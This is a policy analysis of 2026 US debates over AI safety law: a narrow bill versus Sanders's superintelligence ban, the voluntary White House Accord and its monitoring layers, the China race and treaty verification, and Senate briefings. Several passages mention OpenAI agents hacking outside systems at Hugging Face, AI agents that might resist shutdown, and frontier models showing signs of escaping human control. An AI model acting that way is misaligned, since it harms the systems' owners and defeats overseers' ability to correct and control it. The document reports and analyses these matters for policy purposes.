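A narrow bill is more likely to pass than Sanders's. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even a majority party usually needs help from the other side. Two Republicans, Thune and Cruz, took part in the September talks, and Thune told reporters that Congress could set guardrails "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national rules, with what its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called "a bias toward meaningful action over policy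 perfection". Outside the talks, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

A narrower law would be easier to pass than a ban, but it would still be difficult. On the day before Sanders's briefing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. Kennedy thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too. President Trump had said on 14 September that the government already had adequate powers, which suggested that he would not sign new rules. Democrats will control both houses from January, as *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes, but they will not have the two-thirds majority in each house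 needed to override a veto.

The better argument for the narrow route is that officials can test for the risks it covers. To find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons, researchers can give a planning task to two groups with similar training, let only one group use the model, and have experts compare the results. The national laboratories are a sensible place to run the nuclear tests, because their staff know which information is dangerous and can keep it secret. Neither kind of test requires a definition of superintelligence. If a model gives substantial help with either kind of weapon, the government has a specific reason to block its release, and a judge can review the evidence.

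Governments can also reduce these risks without regulating models. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. There is no comparable defence against a system that has already escaped human control.

A narrow law could also be put into practice sooner. The Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers, while Sanders's bill would create a new department. Auditors who learned to inspect frontier models under a modest law would be available if Congress later wanted a stricter one. A general duty may also stay useful longer than a technical threshold, because courts and officials can expect more of a "reasonable" developer as safety methods improve. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that many AI bills treat the technology as static, so their definitions may not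 fit future models.

### Is it too weak?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the risk will become very small only after many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. The project's forecasters estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both can be right, because a delay can set one company back substantially and still barely slow the industry if other companies carry on.

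Supporters can reply that Congress could strengthen a modest law later, and that a bill that never passes protects nobody. This argument depends on Congress having time to pass a second law. If Hinton is right that Congress may have only a year, the first law would need to cover loss of control, and a law limited to biological and nuclear threats would do little about that. The criticism applies much less to Amodei's version because it would let the government intervene during training.

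A weak federal law that barred states from going further could leave companies with fewer obligations than before. In June a House draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends "surgical" preemption, confined to the safety functions that a federal law covers. By November Amodei wanted more freedom for the states, with federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. States could then go beyond a weak federal law, but that would remove one of the law's main attractions for companies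 that want a single national rulebook.

### Does it protect the largest companies?

Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. A large company can spread the cost of audits and risk assessments over more sales. But the Senate draft would apply only to the most capable models, and a company that can pay to train one can probably pay for an audit. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that do not work at the frontier.

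A more serious concern is that, under a duty of care, the leading developers could partly set the standard for judging their own conduct. Courts often treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable, though they can find a whole industry careless. Independent auditors and detailed government rules would reduce the developers' influence over the standard.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company might well like a rule that kept everyone in place. But Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress wrote the speed limit that way, the leader would have to wait while companies behind it used their newest models at once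 and could catch up.

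## The case against binding limits, and the dispute over China

President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development and sees little need for new safety laws. On 13 September, three days before Sanders's briefing and a day after Amodei had urged the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to "keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that "we can put guardrails" on the technology but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unspecified "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

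### The opponents' reasons

The administration's official argument is about growth. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump attributed American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

Republican senators made similar points at a Capitol Hill event in April, which The Washington Times (2026) covered. Bernie Moreno of Ohio complained that Sanders wanted to ban AI, adding, "I don't even think he knows what that means." He wanted AI's supporters to tell positive stories, such as how AI could raise wages. Tim Sheehy of Montana warned that if every state wrote its own rules, companies would move to the states that welcomed them.

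The growth argument is strongest against rules that affect many businesses or stop construction, such as Sanders's data centre moratorium. It is weaker against limits on a few frontier models, because businesses could keep using existing models, although they would lose whatever better ones would have added.

Some Democrats also think Sanders goes too far. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey representative who co-leads his party's commission on AI, said in June that Sanders wanted to "put AI in a box and lock it up", which was "not reality". Punchbowl News' *AI giants face Dem backlash* also reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, opposes a data centre moratorium and argues that the buildings use much less water than many people think. Moreno and Gottheimer spoke months before Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, so neither was responding to that proposal or to the summer's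 events.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, is more suspicious of the companies. In September he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission, a question Bolt (2026) recounts approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. When Amodei set out his proposed law in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*.

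Sacks is right that any company can stop on its own, and Anthropic did delay a training run in November. But a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Anthropic presumably asked for a "lawful" way to slow down because of that risk.

People who favour regulation can also suspect that AI companies would bend the rules in their own favour. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump "a fool" for thinking no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either. Congress could respond to that risk by writing the rules without the companies. Sacks's preferred alternative relies on them even more.

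### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration chose to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, an approach the vice president praised in September, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The June executive order set up a voluntary system in which companies give the government early access to advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the order asked for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

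On 4 August, officials and the leading AI companies agreed on a further voluntary framework at the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the framework private, which annoyed smaller AI companies. The framework is open to the same objection that Sacks makes to legislation, because large companies helped shape it. Their smaller competitors also could not read it.

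Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and the accord is public. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceX's xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch that day, but Amazon did not sign.

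Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that each company should set up:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
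- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of the others

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological, and chemical risks. It also covers models that hack into systems in ways their developers did not intend, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

But nobody can enforce the accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had just signed it, called it only "a start". According to the text, though, it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time".

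When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team would not solve that problem by itself, because OpenAI's staff had already warned executives. The auditor and the board committee might solve it if they saw such warnings and could make executives act on them.

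Congress passed no AI legislation that day. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, promised to "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to a bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill without a vote. It would have created an AI Safety Board to set enforceable standards and given it access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz objected, saying the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

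The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
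| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies will write the standards that auditors check, and they will hire the auditors a month before they have to settle those standards. They have no deadline for completing an audit. METR's investigation of the July attack showed how much an outsider can learn when a company opens its records, but OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine. An auditor will need broader access, which the reported commitments do not guarantee.

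### What the administration means by "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the legal meaning is unchanged. The term covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, so it would include an email spam filter.

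Sanders's bill uses "superintelligence" only for AI that is broadly superhuman or able to destroy or disempower humanity. The accord's title therefore does not show that its signatories agreed to anything about superintelligence in that sense.

Trump says he prefers the new term because AI is "not artificial, it's super". He has called people who do not use it "the enemy", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). If the administration's usage spreads, a voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably conclude that he wants to ban all AI, which Moreno had already claimed in April.

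The order also asks Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a new definition of superintelligence for Congress to enact. A bill can define its own terms, so Sanders could still use his own definition. But federal law could end up with two definitions, one of which covers almost everything the other leaves out.

### The June action against Anthropic

The administration has gone beyond voluntary promises. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing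 requirement.

The action supports Trump's claim that the government already has strong powers over AI. It also weakens the argument that the industry could not tolerate binding limits, since the administration imposed one and the company had its models back on the market within three weeks. Under a law, companies would at least know in advance what could get a model withdrawn and how to challenge the decision. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework.

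### Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists

Sanders answers the China objection by saying that the two countries should negotiate. On 29 April 2026 he held a 75-minute public panel at the Capitol with Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Two Chinese scholars joined by video: Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panelists thought warnings like Hinton's were not overstated.

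The newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng told Sanders that scientists had neither the evidence nor a practical method to keep superintelligence safe. Citing the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, he said a mathematical proof of complete safety might be impossible. Turing showed that no single procedure can predict what every possible computer program will do, which doesn't rule out proving something useful about a particular program. Zeng advised making AI as safe as possible before going further, and that advice doesn't depend on Turing's theorem.

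Zeng's position was closer to a conditional pause than to Sanders's bill. He was not asking for a permanent ban. "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI," he said. He thought developers had designed current systems badly and that a better design might produce a superintelligence that cared about people.

Xue called the idea of an AI race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative". He accepted that they were rivals but wanted them to find "safe zones" where their interests overlapped, such as shared safety standards and technical protocols. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he said. He said international efforts were fragmented, partly because of that rivalry and partly because AI changes faster than governments can respond.

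Xue's account of China's rules might surprise supporters of Sanders's bill. He said Chinese regulators act quickly and fix gaps later, work with companies to identify risks, and punish heavily only when there is a clear danger to the public interest. Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments. China does have binding regulations, including rules for generative AI services, but the approach to punishment Xue describes is closer to the White House Accord than to 20-year prison sentences.

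American critics attacked the panel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. A Washington Post editorial dismissed Sanders's hopes of cooperation as a dangerous "fantasy", and Fox News accused him of "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials".

The critics had some reason to be wary of the guests. Xue advises the Chinese government, so his assurance that there is no race is weak evidence of what it will do. Neither scholar offered a Chinese halt or had the authority to offer one. But talking to China about AI was not a fringe idea. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House and the Chinese government were considering putting AI on the agenda for a summit between Trump and Xi. Bessent was also arguing about who should write the standards, and the United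 States would have to talk to China to persuade it to accept American ones.

### Would a pause hand China the lead?

In June, Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies continued at their present speed, the Chinese companies would catch up after six to nine months and finish the year three to six months ahead. A pause of less than six months would shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

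That calculation assumes Chinese companies could keep improving their models at the same speed without American models ahead of them. There are two reasons to doubt this.

One is computing power. On 6 November, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. With both at full capacity, a training run that took Colossus 2 one month would take the Chinese site about 14 months. China has plenty of energy, but the Chinese company Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

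This estimate compares single sites, so it does not measure the gap between the two countries. Chinese companies can spread work over several data centres and develop methods that need less computation. Their supply of chips may also improve. The AI company DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported. Running a model for users is easier than training a frontier model, but a long pause would give Huawei time to catch up on both.

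The other reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

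Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a disagreement about how much distillation matters. An American official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the argument that a pause would give China the lead becomes weaker, because distillation helps a developer catch up much more than it helps one pull ahead. Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale, but they would soon run out of stronger models to copy.

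The United States would therefore probably lose much of its lead if it paused, but it is less clear that China would move far ahead. The risk grows with the length of the pause, so it is smaller for the narrower proposals. An audit or a 60-day wait would delay a company much less than a halt of unknown length.

The value of the lead is also in dispute. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes that the winner can control the AI it builds. If Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra are right that developers cannot yet do this, the first country to build a superintelligence might lose control of it before gaining any advantage. That risk is also a strong reason to want China to stop, because a superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese company would endanger Americans even if American companies had paused.

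### Would China stop?

Chinese officials have become more open about the danger. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

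These statements are evidence that Chinese leaders will tolerate public discussion of the risk and may share some of the concern, but they do not commit China to slowing down. A government could pass strict rules on chatbots and safety testing while urging its companies to build more powerful models, and a party journal can publish an essay without any change in policy.

A halt by both the United States and China would preserve the American lead, so a Chinese leader who expects to catch up has a reason to refuse it, though one who expects to stay behind, or who fears losing control of AI more than losing the race, has a reason to accept. Americans who worry about the lead should find a mutual halt more attractive than a halt by the United States alone, but people who cite China often object to both without distinguishing them.

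The American position is also an obstacle. Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have offered the other a mutual halt, so the claim that China would refuse one is a prediction.

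### How each side could check on the other

Even under a sincere agreement, each country would need ways to verify that the other was keeping its promises. Under the Reagan–Gorbachev treaty of 1987, which Sanders cites as a precedent, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors watched an American one. They could do this because missiles are large and have to leave the factory.

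The buildings and chips that AI needs are also hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre and compare its electricity use with what its owners had declared. An outside group estimated the capacity of Huawei's site, which suggests China could not easily conceal many sites of that size.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions with an existing one. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of the work or monitoring equipment that neither side could tamper with. Either could expose commercial or military secrets, so each country would have to accept some risk of spying to be able to check on the other.

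The limit's level also affects how easy it would be to cheat. Sanders's bill would pause training above 10^25 operations. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, could reach that threshold in about 116 days. With a limit 100 times higher, the same site would need more than 30 years. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high limit much more reliably than a low one, but a high limit would allow more powerful models. It also would not prevent improvements that need little computation, such as giving an existing model better tools.

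No two countries are known to have tried any of these tools on each other's frontier AI. "Pacing the Frontier", which AI company employees signed in July, asks the government to help develop the tools, which suggests that people inside the companies do not think they are ready. The lack of ready tools is a good argument against relying on a treaty now and for paying engineers to build them. Building them would not require either country to slow down.

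### What would settle the dispute

A trial would provide the most useful evidence. The United States and China could each open one data centre to the other's inspectors and run both declared and undeclared training jobs there. The inspectors would report which jobs they detected, and each host would check whether any confidential information had leaked. If the inspectors caught nearly all of the undeclared jobs, opponents could no longer argue that a deal would be impossible to verify at declared sites. If they missed many, a mutual pause would depend on trust that the two countries do not have. Finding undeclared sites would need a separate test.

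Congress could also test China's willingness to reciprocate without first stopping American companies. It could pass a pause that took effect only when China accepted the same limit and inspections, and that ended if either country broke the terms. A Chinese refusal would support Trump's view that restraint would be one-sided. If China accepted and let the inspectors in, his fear of losing the lead would no longer be a reason to reject the pause, although his objection about growth would remain.

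American companies could test the claim about distillation sooner by blocking Chinese developers' access to their newest models as fully as they can. If Chinese progress slowed sharply, that would suggest China depends on leading American models and would struggle to overtake them during a pause. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate, Sacks's figure of six to nine months would look like a realistic limit on how long the United States could safely pause alone.

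## What private briefings have changed in the Senate

Private briefings have taught senators about AI, but there is little sign that they have changed how the Senate votes. The closest precedent for Sanders's briefing is a series of closed sessions that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, ran in 2023. Schumer largely controlled the Senate's schedule and spent months on the effort, but it led to few AI laws. Sanders had one hour and no control over the schedule, although by September 2026 senators had newer reasons to worry about AI.

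### Schumer's sessions in 2023

Schumer worked in a bipartisan group of four with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They first met the day after Altman testified to Congress in May 2023 and then talked almost weekly, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*.

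That summer the group organised three briefings for senators. About 70 attended a classified one on 11 July, where the speakers included the deputy defence secretary and the director of national intelligence. Schumer called it a "candid, wake up call", according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*.

Nine closed AI Insight Forums followed between September and December. Schumer invited all 100 senators to the first, on 13 September 2023, and more than 60 took part. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) report in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that there were almost two dozen guests, including civil rights and labour leaders as well as the technology executives. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, which would have filled a little over an hour of the roughly three-hour session.

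An attendee told the two reporters that Elon Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, raised existential risks. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the AI licensing that other companies favoured. Independent assessments of AI systems seemed to have broad support, but three years later senators were still negotiating over the idea.

| | First Insight Forum, 2023 | Sanders's briefing, 2026 |
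|---|---|---|
| Host | The majority leader, with a bipartisan group | One senator from the minority side |
| Length | About three hours | One hour (planned) |
| Guests | Almost two dozen | Three (announced) |
| AI company executives | Several | None announced |
| Senators present | More than 60 | Unknown |
| Public record | Guest list, written statements, Schumer's opening remarks | None |

Sanders's format allowed a fuller argument. If his three speakers took ten minutes each, they had time to explain why an AI agent might resist being shut down, and half the hour was left for questions. But the 2023 guests disagreed with one another in front of the senators. Even the forum on "doomsday scenarios" that December included Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. Omaar (2023) titled the first part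 of her written statement "Fears about god-like AI".

### The argument over closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that Schumer had kept the press out of the first forum. She accused him of giving large technology companies "special treatment" and complained that senators just sat there and asked no questions (Confino, 2023, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*). Josh Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and wanted the executives at a public hearing instead.

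Schumer answered that senators needed expert help with a highly technical subject. In a Dear Colleague letter quoted in Fortune (2023), he promised that the forums would build on the committees' work by "supercharging the Senate's typical process". He also compared them to the process behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $280 billion, much of it for American chip manufacturing and research. That comparison was optimistic. Senators who agree on a goal can often settle how much to spend on it, but in 2023 the Senate had not agreed on what AI companies should have to do.

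His defence explains why senators needed experts but not why the public couldn't listen. Mike Capps, who ran the AI company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, gave a better reason. He recalls in *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) that nobody was after a partisan "zinger" for television. He also thought the senators' questions were strong and well informed, so Warren's complaint about silent senators does not seem to hold for the later forums.

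Sanders announced no speakers from the companies, so Warren's and Hawley's complaint about them does not apply to him, but their complaint about secrecy applies to him more than it did to Schumer. The statement Tegmark submitted to a forum in October 2023 is still online, so anyone can check what he recommended to senators then, but not what he told them in 2026. Sanders could have asked each speaker for a written statement and still kept the senators' questions private.

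### What the 2023 sessions produced

Schumer had hoped to pass bipartisan legislation within about a year. In May 2024, eight months after the first forum, his Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page roadmap that left committees to write the bills. The group wanted Congress to work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation, pass the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and data, and fund the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models. The physicist Max Tegmark applauded the roadmap as an "important step toward tangible legislation" in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024).

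Most of that legislation did not pass. Axios (2024) reported in December that the Senate Commerce Committee had rescheduled its session on the AI bills several times. Lawmakers had also hoped to attach several AI measures to must-pass bills, but a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz, would not agree. One measure would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. It had support from industry and members of both parties, but Cruz saw it and similar bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Neither that bill nor the CREATE AI Act passed before the Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress did not provide the $32 billion a year either.

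One idea in the roadmap did become law. The group had supported considering legislation against sharing intimate images without consent, and in May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, including ones made with AI. Victims and their families campaigned for the act, and its Senate sponsors, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were not in Schumer's group, so the forums deserve little of the credit. The two senators were also negotiating the AI safety bill in September 2026. The act's passage suggests that a narrow bill with Cruz's support has better prospects than a broad consensus without it.

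The senators' main problem in 2024 was that a few of them could block a bill, not that they knew too little. Those who came to learn largely agreed with each other. Young said he had expected more disagreement at the forums about the government's role and had been "frankly a little surprised" by how little there was. Another briefing would help overcome the blocking only if it persuaded one of the senators responsible.

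The sessions may still have had effects that are harder to trace. Capps saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes at his forum, and staff write most of the text of bills. But according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, many of the advances senators heard about in those sessions are now obsolete, and Congress paid little attention to AI afterwards. A senator who attended all nine forums would have learned nothing there about agents breaking out of a test, because the Hugging Face incident was more than two years away.

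Tegmark's earlier experience is a reason to be cautious about his optimism after Sanders's briefing. At the second forum, in October 2023, he was already grateful for a bipartisan spirit but warned that Congress was moving too slowly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. He was still asking for binding rules three years later.

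### Other ways to put pressure on AI companies

An investigation can produce evidence that a briefing can't. Hawley, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman a letter in September requesting answers to 16 questions and many documents about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's internal policies. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that he objected to the "many important details" OpenAI had redacted from its account. He also said it was reckless for the company to keep testing after it detected the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

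Cotra could tell senators what OpenAI had let her see, while Hawley can ask for what it withheld. If the company refuses, his committee can consider a subpoena. His letter did not oblige OpenAI to answer, and no reply is publicly known two months after his deadline of 1 October. Hawley will lose the chair in January, when Republicans lose their majority, though a Democratic successor could continue the investigation.

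Letters are quicker, and any senator can send one. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reported that lawmakers made separate demands for information in the week before the briefing. A letter without a committee's backing works only if it embarrasses the recipient into acting. In August, Sanders asked three chief executives to pause AI development, and none of them stopped it altogether.

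Company executives can also see senators privately, without inviting anyone who disagrees with them. Altman met lawmakers in Washington in July. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) had reported in June, in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, that he and Sanders spent an hour discussing public ownership of AI. That gave one executive as long with one senator as Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra together had with the whole Senate. But access doesn't guarantee influence, and within three months of the meeting Sanders was calling for a ban on the technology Altman's company hopes to build.

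The select committee that House Democrats want is potentially the most powerful of these tools. A select committee is a temporary committee on a single subject. It usually cannot send bills to the floor, but this one could issue subpoenas, make executives testify under oath, and publish what it learned. LaCasse reports that Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California led the push and that Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, was said to be open to the idea. The Democrats have since won the House, so the most likely obstacle is now their own colleagues, some of whom sit on committees that already oversee AI and may not want to share the work.

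### The record after 16 September

The bills and negotiations in the Senate were under way before Sanders's briefing. Five days before it, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described the alarm in Congress and attributed it to warnings from Anthropic's researchers. On 15 September, Solender reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill to have the government assess advanced AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote to congressional leaders. The two had proposed licensing high-risk AI the day before Schumer's first forum in 2023, so neither that forum nor Sanders's briefing can explain their interest.

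Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence a week after the briefing but had announced it on 3 September. No senator is known to have formally added their name to the bill as a cosponsor because of the briefing. Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

One change to the bill came at a time when the briefing could have influenced it. Between 3 and 23 September, Sanders and Casar removed AI that only matches human performance from the bill's definition of superintelligence. Hinton, Tegmark or Cotra might have suggested this, since all three know how much depends on the definition. But OpenAI's release of Astra had already given the sponsors a reason to narrow it on their own.

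On 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the Commerce Committee talks, the most important negotiations, could advance that week. Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the talks had stalled. "I’m frustrated by that," Cruz said. The briefing probably had nothing to do with the breakdown, since the senators were already disagreeing on 11 September about how far the bill should go, but it clearly did not create enough pressure to settle their disagreement.

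Two attempts to pass other AI bills without a recorded vote, a procedure that any one senator can stop, also failed. John Kennedy's came the day before the briefing, too early for the speakers to have influenced it. Mark Warner's came on 29 September. The safety board in his bill resembles the FDA, at least in spirit, and Hinton said the FDA comparison had resonated with lawmakers at the briefing. Warner may have heard Hinton, but he had been warning since 2023 that Congress should not leave AI to the technology companies the way it had left social media to them.

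The calendar also made quick action harder. The House was about to begin a six-week recess that would last until after the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that it would do nothing on AI before leaving. Pergram (2026), in *Congress faces a crisis*, contrasted Hinton's warning that Congress had a year at most with the gridlock and elections that could delay a law. By early December, the Senate was not known to have held a recorded vote on any AI safety bill, and no Senate hearing is known to have resulted from the briefing.

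Several senators became more outspoken in late November. Mark Kelly of Arizona asked for "safeguards and independent examiners" inside AI companies, and Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the issue off until next year. According to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), they were responding to an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their strongest models could not be released safely. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland also called for action, and Sanders repeated his demand for a pause. Kelly, Schatz and Van Hollen are all Democrats, so this is not evidence of the bipartisan concern Sanders had hoped to build.

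No senator is known to have cited the briefing as a reason for a bill, a vote or a change of mind. Sanders told the Senate in his December speech that it was "time for Congress to start listening to experts", eleven weeks after he had invited senators to hear from experts at the briefing.

### What voters added

Voters gave senators a different reason to pay attention. In November they approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Giella cites a Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans were "strongly opposed" to building AI data centres in their area. Her article doesn't give the sample size or full wording of that poll, or of Politico's poll on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. The wording matters especially for Politico's, because its figure of about two in three combines people who see a "moderate" risk with people who expect a catastrophe.

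Senators have more reason to respond to these results than to a private talk by Hinton, because voters can remove them from office. But a senator could satisfy voters who oppose data centres with a bill on electricity prices that doesn't mention loss of control over AI.

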